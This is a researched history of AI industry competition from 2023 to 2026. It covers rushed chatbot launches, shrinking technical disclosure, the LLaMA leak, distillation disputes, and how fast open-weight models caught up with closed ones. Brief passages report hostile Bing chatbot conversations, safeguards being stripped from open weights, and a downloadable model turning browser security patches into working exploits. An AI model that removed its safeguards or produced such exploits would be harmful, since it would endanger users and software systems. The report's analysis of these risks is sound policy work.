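| 6 February | Google | Announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA | 68 |
| 7 February | Microsoft | Presents a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI chatbot | 69 |
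| 7 February | Baidu | Says it will launch a chatbot called Ernie Bot | 69 |
| 14 March | Anthropic | Releases Claude | 104 |
| 16 March | Baidu | Presents Ernie Bot to invited users | 106 |
| 21 March | Google | Opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain | 111 |

Google moved whole departments to AI products, as ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reported in December. It gave the team building its chatbot 100 days, according to Quartz's summary of a 2025 Wired history. Managers also shortened the reviews that had stopped LaMDA. An internal presentation described a fast track called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" the risk Google was willing to take. Later in 2023, The Information found that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and finish in a day, and that work that used to take three months took a week.

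Google's haste shows that its earlier caution was not based on a fixed standard of safety, because LaMDA cannot have become much safer between November and March. Either Google now accepted more risk to its users, or it reasoned that one more chatbot would add little harm when millions of people were already using ChatGPT. Concern for its reputation also favored a release, since after November having no chatbot looked worse than having a flawed one. Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

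Microsoft, which had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, could respond without building its own chatbot model. Within days, some users of the new Bing reported hostile and disturbing conversations, so Microsoft limited the length of chats. Microsoft's and Google's demonstrations both contained factual errors.

Baidu took the longest to release a chatbot to the general public. It had the means to build one, having trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan in 2021, but it used recorded demonstrations when it presented Ernie Bot in March 2023, and its shares fell. After receiving government approval, it opened Ernie Bot to everyone in China on 31 August, nine months after ChatGPT's launch. Baidu had some extra time because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

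These companies already had large language models, so the months between ChatGPT and its competitors measure how long they took to turn a model into a product, which is much faster than training one from scratch.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day as Claude. It had finished training the model in August 2022, so it was already testing a much better model when it launched ChatGPT with a weaker one. GPT-4 scored 86% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5, and stayed ahead of its public competitors for about a year. OpenAI's long technical report on the model contained very little that a competitor could copy.

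| Detail | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers, learning rate and other settings | Listed for eight model sizes | Withheld |
| Training compute | 3.14E+23 FLOP | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia GPUs in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training text | Five sources and their proportions | Public and licensed data, with no list |
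| Test results | Published | Published |

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for withholding technical details about the model. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge the next day that competition was the more pressing reason for the moment, and that safety would become more important later. He was probably being honest, since putting safety first would have made OpenAI look better. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past.

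The report did disclose one technical result that competitors could use. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Other companies could learn from this that the regular gains from scale continued well beyond GPT-3, but not how to achieve them.

The report also discussed the danger of a race. OpenAI had asked forecasters how it could launch GPT-4 without hurrying its competitors, and they suggested waiting another six months and publicizing it less than GPT-3. The report added that recent experience had shown the limits of a quiet launch when the public could easily try something new, a description that fits ChatGPT well.

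### Publishing less

Google changed its rules for publishing research at about the same time. At a meeting early in 2023, Dean told staff that the company would hold back papers until it had used the work in products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article. Google had already tightened the rules for its language model teams after the "code red" in December. One employee at the meeting felt that OpenAI had been beating Google in its own field. When Google introduced PaLM 2 that May, it did not disclose the number of parameters, as it had for PaLM a year earlier. Anthropic has never disclosed Claude's parameter count.

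The limits later became stricter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and put others through several rounds of approval. (Google had merged its main AI laboratory with DeepMind in April 2023, another response to the competition.) The company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could be true, because a laboratory can publish that many papers and still withhold the few results that matter most to a competitor.

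The Foundation Model Transparency Index began in October 2023, so it cannot show how disclosure changed with GPT-4. Wan and colleagues note that the average disclosure score that first year was 37 out of 100. It rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, losing most of that gain. Much of the 2024 rise came from a new procedure in which companies sent the researchers reports containing previously unpublished facts. In 2025 OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

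The questions changed in 2025, so the ranking of companies is safer to compare than their scores. Of the six companies assessed in all three years, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025. Competition cannot be the whole explanation, since IBM scored 95 in 2025 and AI21 Labs had risen from 25 to 66 in two years, though both sell mainly to businesses and neither was trying to build the world's strongest model. Stanford HAI, the institute that presented the results, concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all ranked in the middle. Wan's group suspects that they want to avoid a very low score but gain nothing from a high one.

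In December 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading language model developers would be more closed on average than they were then, in every following year until AI transforms the world. So far he has been right each year about technical detail. In 2022 outsiders knew the size and training compute of GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, but since 2023 the leading companies have kept these numbers secret for their best models. If the forecast were judged correct today, its Brier score (the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) would be (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A 50% forecast would score 0.25.

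The conclusion is less clear if access counts as openness. Nobody outside Google could use PaLM in 2022, but by the end of 2023 anyone could chat with its successor. Cottier also did not foresee how suddenly the change would come. His case studies had led him to think that developers still had strong reasons to publish their models' settings, partly to attract good researchers. Three months later OpenAI published none of these settings, but its product had a hundred million users, which gave it other ways to attract researchers.

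### Who could afford to compete

Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, at least eight times Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final run. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI later found that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises tenfold in about two years and eight months. Kaplan, by then at Anthropic, said in a statement to the US Senate that spending could still grow a great deal.

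After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had to pay for computing to serve the public as well as for research. Altman testified in 2026 that the company realised in 2023 it would need far more computing for both. By the time of the trial it had raised about $175 billion, according to Lopatto (2026), who reported from the courtroom.

Suleyman's career shows how expensive it had become to compete. He left Google to found Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. By comparison, EleutherAI had trained the largest downloadable model of early 2022 on 96 GPUs of the previous generation. Inflection's chatbot still never caught up with ChatGPT, and Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff in early 2024. Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google later that year, in a deal that reportedly cost the company $2.7 billion. Start-ups could still hire good researchers,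 but they struggled to stay independent.

The two start-ups that kept up, OpenAI and Anthropic, had large investments from cloud companies. By early 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Google bought a stake in Anthropic for about $300 million in late 2022 or early 2023 and promised up to $2 billion more in October 2023. It also competed with Anthropic and sold it computing power. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in September 2023 and doubled that amount a year later.

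### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about these deals. A year later, FTC staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained shares in their partners' revenue or profits, rights to be consulted on some decisions, and some exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, so a large part of each investment came back to the investor as sales.

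The FTC's staff worried that such deals could leave other start-ups short of chips and engineers, make it costly for OpenAI or Anthropic to change supplier, and give the investors confidential information about models that competed with theirs. The staff had the contracts to support their description of the terms, but they had less evidence about the consequences. They presented these as matters to watch and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

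In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia to developers of large AI models. It feared that a few companies could use their control of chips, data and popular products to shape the market for AI.

The CMA then considered whether it could investigate individual deals as mergers. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, and cleared it. It found that it had no power to investigate the three large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic as mergers. Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell below the size required by British law, and Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was the closest case. In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since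 2019 but had not since gained control of it, partly because OpenAI had recently become freer to buy computing elsewhere. The CMA stressed that this decision concerned only its own powers and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

A US court gave the most direct evidence that ChatGPT had increased competition. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in online search. In choosing a remedy a year later, he declined to break up the company. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). But he banned the exclusive contracts through which Google had distributed its search engine, as Tech Policy Press explains.

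The threat had appeared quickly. According to MLex, no witness at the first trial, in late 2023, had testified that chatbots would soon endanger search engines. But the judge found that chatbots were still far from replacing search engines. He also found that the AI summaries Google had added to its results had raised the number of searches in the United States by 1.5% to 2%. LaMDA's opponents at Google had feared a drop in searches, although a summary on Google's own page threatens its advertising less than a separate chatbot does.

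### Earlier access and fewer details

Rivalry brought chatbots to the public sooner. If OpenAI had kept to its planned date of March 2023, ChatGPT would have appeared about three and a half months later. The effect on Google was probably larger, because it had refused to release LaMDA for more than two years and then released a version of it less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic had tied Claude's release to what others had already made public, so ChatGPT's release brought Claude's forward too.

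Other developers no longer had the technical details that companies used to publish, but this mattered little to the richest of them. Cottier had estimated that a full list of settings saved about 8% of the computing cost of copying GPT-3. If the same share applied to GPT-4, a competitor without the settings would have spent about $8 million more on a $100 million project. Meanwhile, every large company had learned from ChatGPT's success that customers wanted such a product, which had been the main doubt at Google. Small groups could not have paid to train a copy of GPT-4 even with full instructions. Researchers who wanted to study the model or check OpenAI's claims lost more, because they could not find out how it was designed or what text it was trained on.

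New ideas matter more than settings. OpenAI built GPT-1 on the transformer, which Google had published in 2017, within months of inventing it. With a six-month publication delay like Google DeepMind's, OpenAI could still have had ChatGPT ready by 2022. If Google had kept the transformer as a trade secret, OpenAI would have had to invent something equally good itself.

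## LLaMA and open weights as a business strategy, 2023 to 2024

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced four language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers. A week later anyone could download them, and outsiders soon turned them into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. By the end of the year, developers in France, Abu Dhabi and China were giving away their own models. OpenAI, by contrast, had kept GPT-4's size secret when it released the model less than three weeks after Meta's announcement. A downloadable model matched GPT-4 in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released it.

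### Why a small model could match GPT-3

The four LLaMA models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many parameters. That version scored 46.9% on the MMLU exam questions, against 43.9% for GPT-3, and did better on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both models had scores.

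Most of the explanation is text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and Meta trained LLaMA-13B on 1 trillion. DeepMind's Chinchilla formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00. LLaMA-13B comes out almost the same, with a larger penalty for limited size and a smaller one for limited text:

1.69 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 2.02

Yet LLaMA-13B took only a quarter of GPT-3's training compute:

6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8E+22 FLOP

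Meta's model was close to the cheapest equivalent of GPT-3 that Cottier had calculated a few months earlier. DeepMind fitted the formula behind that calculation to its own training text, so it is only a rough guide to another company's models. Meta also used improvements to the transformer that other developers had published since 2020.

Touvron's group at Meta deliberately trained its models on more data than DeepMind recommended for their size, to get models that needed less computing power to run. DeepMind recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion. LLaMA-13B could run on a single GPU, so people without a data centre could use it.

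All the training text came from public sources, mainly Common Crawl, and some of the books came from EleutherAI's Pile. The final run for LLaMA-13B took 135,168 GPU-hours, or about $390,000 at the 2022 rental price of $2.90 an hour. Touvron and colleagues estimated that the whole project used 2,048 GPUs for about five months, so the four finished models took about a quarter of the computing.

### The leak

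Meta approved applicants one at a time, and its licence forbade commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link on the anonymous forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, in which users copy a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central copy to delete. Solaiman had warned of this weakness in restricted downloads.

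Meta did not deny the leak. It told VICE that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright complaint about one copy.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still had no access but any malicious person could find the files. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, similarly argued that researchers who respected Meta's licence were at a disadvantage. A Stanford team, for example, had built a chatbot from LLaMA and was holding back its weights during talks with Meta.

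On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They said Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, and asked what risks it had assessed and how many researchers it had approved for access. They acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws and could keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they thought developers could control abuse better by keeping a model on their own computers.

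The senators' main example was a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The comparison was not quite fair, because OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a plain text predictor, like the models EleutherAI had published earlier. The senators had a stronger case that the leak was foreseeable. Meta's copyright complaint suggests that the company minded the leak, though the senators also noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success, which might suggest otherwise.

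Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but restated Meta's commitment to open science. Policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, called the letter part of a "politics of intimidation" against open source.

The leak also ended the wait for a downloadable model at least as good as GPT-3. By the strict standard, the wait had lasted 33 months, counting from OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3.

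### Imitating ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars

LLaMA continued text well but was poor at following instructions. OpenAI had solved this problem by paying people to write and rank answers. Two university teams instead used distillation, fine-tuning LLaMA on the output of OpenAI's models.

The Stanford team began with 175 tasks written by people. It repeatedly gave a few of them as examples to one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which generated similar tasks and their answers. The team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the results and called the new model Alpaca. A Berkeley-led group made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT.

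| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 |
| Starting model | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
| Data | 52,000 instructions with answers | About 70,000 conversations |
| Cost of the data | Under $500 in API fees | Nothing, since users had posted it |
| Cost of fine-tuning | Under $100 | About $300 |

These costs exclude the computing Meta had used to train LLaMA. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 to grade the answers of several chatbots, and announced that Vicuna had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If that was right, anyone who bought access to a model could copy it by training another model on its answers.

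Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected about 87,000 examples of ChatGPT's output, more than half of them conversations from ShareGPT, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on different amounts of this data. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

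But on tests with known right answers, which covered exam questions, factual questions and programming, the imitations did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help, but a larger starting model did. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, the best imitation gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. The crowd workers had judged the style of the answers and missed the errors, and GPT-4 gave similarly high ratings when used as a judge. This casts doubt on Vicuna's 90%, which also came from GPT-4's ratings.

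Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. When Gudibande's group had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 factual questions and answers like those in one of the tests, a LLaMA model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's score on that test. The group concluded that copying everything ChatGPT could do would take an enormous and varied set of its output, or a better starting model. The experiments used no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so they don't show what a company with a stronger model and far more data could achieve. In 2023, though, selling access did less to help OpenAI's competitors than Alpaca seemed to show, and Meta's weights were more useful than ChatGPT's answers to anyone trying to match ChatGPT.

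### Why companies gave weights away

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat here means a lasting advantage over competitors. The researcher argued that hobbyists using LLaMA were solving in weeks problems that large companies had found difficult, such as running a model on a phone or adapting one in an evening. He thought Meta had gained the most, because outsiders were improving its design without pay and it could use their work in its own products. He wanted Google to give away small models too.

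The memo expressed one employee's opinion, based partly on Vicuna's comparison with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues published their results three weeks later. Sales also went against the prediction. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026. But the memo was right that a company could benefit from giving a model away, and Google released its first downloadable Gemma models in February 2024.

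Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in partnership with Microsoft. This time anyone could download the weights and use them commercially, unless their products had more than 700 million monthly users, a limit that excluded only Meta's largest competitors. Meta said that openness would speed up innovation and make models safer because more people could look for faults.

A year later, Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model," TIME reported. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away without losing sales. He also wanted developers to build on Meta's designs, which would bring improvements and lower costs, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's models as it had depended on Apple's phones. A free model also took customers from OpenAI and Google, a benefit he did not emphasise. Microsoft, despite having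 invested billions in OpenAI, could also profit from Llama by renting customers the computers to run it.

Other developers had different reasons:

| Developer | Early open-weight models | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Falcon 40B, May 2023; Falcon 180B, September 2023 | Prestige for a state-funded institute |
| Alibaba, China | Qwen, from August 2023 | Customers for its cloud computing |
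| Mistral AI, France | Mistral 7B, September 2023; Mixtral, December 2023 | Publicity for a new company |
| DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek LLM 67B, from November 2023; V2, May 2024 | Reputation and recruits |

The benefits in the last column are partly inferred from each developer's position. Mistral's is the easiest to check, because the company gave away its small models first and then, in February 2024, offered its best one, Mistral Large, only through an API.

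Mistral is also an example of researchers taking their expertise to a new company. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-written the LLaMA paper at Meta, and the third, Arthur Mensch, had co-written DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. Within months of founding the company, they released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark they reported, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024).

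DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, also improved fast. Epoch AI tested its models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores 25%. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model scored 21%. DeepSeek-V2, released about half a year later, scored 42% while using only 21 billion parameters per token.

A company will release open weights only as long as doing so suits it. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times as much as GPT-3, which no volunteer group could have paid for. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's records, Meta offered a newer model, Muse Spark, only through an API.

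### The case against release and the replies

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that sharing software and AI models had so far done much more good than harm. They thought some models in the near future would be too dangerous to share, at least at first, because these models might help people make biological weapons or attack power grids.

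Seger's group doubted that openness would make AI safer in the way it usually does ordinary software, where volunteers find a flaw, the developers fix it and users install the new version. Researchers often don't know how to fix a flaw in a model, and a criminal has no reason to install the corrected version. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harmful work, so safety tests done before release may not apply to the model people end up using. Developers can't withdraw downloaded weights as they can API access.

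The group preferred staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. It also wanted developers to test, before publishing a model's weights, what someone could make the model do by fine-tuning it. Under its proposal, governments would step in where the danger was great enough.

Supporters of open weights answered that secrecy has drawbacks too. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told TIME that society needs an open version of any model that becomes basic infrastructure, because people have to be able to trace its faults. He pointed to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data critics could search for bias and copyrighted pictures. Organisations with confidential data may also prefer to run a model on their own machines. Keeping weights private does not prevent all abuse either, since users often find prompts that get round a closed model's safeguards. *Runaway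 LLaMA* argued that earlier open models such as BLOOM had done far more good than harm.

Seger herself said in the same TIME article that nearly all the AI in India's public services was built on open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice the number a year before, but acknowledges that there are few studies of the economic effect.

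The two sides were often talking about different models. Most of the replies concerned models that people could download in 2023, which Seger's group did not consider extremely dangerous. Later events have supported some of the group's warnings. In November 2024 TIME described a Reuters report that Chinese institutions linked to the army had adapted an old Llama model for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, but the company had no practical way to enforce them.

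There is now evidence for the risk of cyberattacks. Software developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws, and delivering updates sooner would help. But nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 now that it has been released, a problem Seger and colleagues had warned about.

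The lag between closed and open models determines how much warning the public gets. If dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, governments have that long to prepare before open models have them too.

### How long GPT-4 stayed ahead

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, closed rivals matched it in about four months and clearly beat it in about a year. GPT-4 scored 33% and Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 35%, which is level given the uncertainty of about 3 points in each score. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored 48%, and its 15-point lead over GPT-4 is too large to be due to chance.

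| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | Time after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, closed | 11 July 2023 | 35% | 4 months |
| Mixtral 8x7B, downloadable | 11 December 2023 | 29% | 9 months |
| Claude 3 Opus, closed | 4 March 2024 | 48% | 12 months |
| Llama 3 70B, downloadable | 18 April 2024 | 38% | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, downloadable | 23 July 2024 | 51% | 16 months |

This test is too hard to rank the weaker models well. GPT-4 scored only 8 points above guessing, and even Mixtral 8x7B was within the margin of error. Epoch AI also used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores lower on Epoch's general index than the original March version. The four-month estimate based on Claude 2 is therefore weak, and 12 months is a better estimate of the lead over closed rivals. OpenAI also kept improving its models during that time, and GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 43% in November 2023.

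Other tests also suggest that no downloadable model matched GPT-4 until well into 2024. *clembench-2024* (2024), which has models play conversational games, measured the gap between the best closed and the best open model. The gap fell from 55 points in June 2023 to 41 in November and 25 in May 2024. Llama 3 70B produced the last improvement, but it scored 35 when versions of GPT-4 scored around 60. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and that the 405-billion-parameter Llama was the one that did.

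In November 2024 Epoch AI published a broader study, led by Cottier, of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. For each benchmark, the researchers compared the dates on which closed and open models first reached a given score. They also compared training compute, which is a rough guide to ability. Cottier told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year", though the lag on individual benchmarks ranged from 5 to 22 months.

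The study's figure of about 16 months for Llama 3.1 405B is correct if the count starts at GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, which was 497 days (16.3 months) before Llama 3.1's on 23 July 2024. The gap is nearly the same when measured by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Nvidia's downloadable Nemotron-4 340B came close in June 2024, with 1.8 × 10²⁵, and Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4's total a month later.

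By July 2024, however, Llama was competing with newer models. *The State of the Art Is Open* notes that Llama beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by some measures. On GPQA Diamond, it was about level with GPT-4o (49%) and behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (56%).

Cloutier and colleagues date the catch-up later. Averaging four tests, they found that Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model behind the free ChatGPT, and that DeepSeek V3 drew almost level with GPT-4o in December 2024. They probably date the first of these events too late. Their account goes straight from Mixtral to Llama 3.1 405B, but *clembench-2024* already had Llama 3 70B ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in May, and *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023) had found open models ahead on some standard tests in late 2023. Their second date shows that matching the GPT-4 of March 2023 was easier than matching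 OpenAI's then-current product.

These figures all count from public release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so outsiders got the weights of an equivalent model nearly two years after training ended. Measured from release, the wait was still about half as long as for GPT-3. GPT-4 was much more expensive than GPT-3, but its capabilities spread faster because Meta had the income to pay for a downloadable equivalent and chose to do so.

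### What competition did to prices

At launch, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In July 2024 OpenAI began selling GPT-4o mini for $0.15 and $0.60. The new model scored 40% on GPQA Diamond, above GPT-4's 33%. In 16 months, the price of that level of ability had fallen 200-fold for input and 100-fold for output, or about 30-fold to 50-fold per year.

Epoch AI's own price series, published in March 2025, gives a similar rate. The price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell about 40-fold per year. For other tests and levels of ability, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Smaller models, better chips and more efficient software all reduced the cost of an answer, so competition doesn't explain the whole fall.

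Competition made companies pass the savings on to customers. Fortune (2024) reported that Google cut the price of output from Gemini 1.5 Pro by 76% between February and October 2024, less than a year after launching the model. When DeepSeek priced V2 very low in May 2024, Alibaba and other Chinese companies cut their prices within weeks, in one case by 97%. Any company that rents GPUs can sell access to a downloadable model, so companies selling the same one compete mainly on price and speed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study by Demirer and colleagues of one online marketplace, where customers switched between open and closed models as their relative prices and abilities changed.

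Prices continued to fall after 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, by Epoch AI's estimate. That August, Epoch AI found that a gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. By August 2026 Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. According to Cloutier and colleagues, this was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

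The newest closed models have kept their customers despite cheaper alternatives. Cloutier's group ran its own tests and found that the open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The group still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it.

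## How long a lead lasts, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI moved ahead again seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B became available. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Most leads since then have lasted months, though estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones still range from two to ten months.

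### What o1 hid and what R1 published

GPT-4 answered most questions almost immediately. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and to try another approach when one failed. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, showed that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. OpenAI did not say how large the model was or how the training worked. It also showed users only a summary of the reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one motive. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and could collect o1's answers, but they could not collect the full reasoning to train their own models.

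DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a method that others could use. The company started from its general model DeepSeek-V3 and gave it mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program can check. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward r. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

score = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

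Suppose the model writes 16 answers and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the right answers, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Older methods needed a second large network to predict how well the model should do, and comparing answers within a group removes that need.

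DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, only in this way. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school pupils, rose from about 16% to 71%, and it learned to write longer reasoning without any examples to imitate. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek let anyone use the weights commercially or distil the model, and its paper described approaches that had failed, but it did not release its training data or code.

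How long o1's lead lasted depends on the version of each model. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview but only 46 days after the full o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also gets 130 days, using an index of benchmark scores. On their own set of harder tests, Cloutier and colleagues found R1 still 12 points behind o1-preview. By their measure, an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. Even this longer estimate is about half the time it took for a downloadable model to match GPT-4.

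### The dispute over distillation

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders could not check how much data these people took or what they did with it.

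DeepSeek responded in the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. The company said it had not deliberately trained DeepSeek-V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly.

Distillation is a poor explanation for the most important step. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek had already published its method of comparing answers within a group. Distillation could still have helped with the rest, for example by making V3 a better starting point. OpenAI's usage records and DeepSeek's training data would settle the question, but neither company has released them.

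In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Gudibande and colleagues had far less data in 2023, when they failed to copy ChatGPT's general abilities with 87,000 examples, and they started from much weaker models than the three companies had. Anthropic's figures are evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but not of how much the answers improved any model.

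In July 2026 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported. The outlet thought the accusation fitted British and American tests in which Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, was much weaker than the best American models at computer attacks. This is plausible, since a model that learns from Claude's answers will learn least where Claude refuses to answer. But a company that had put less effort into security would get the same result, and Moonshot's next model did much better a few months later.

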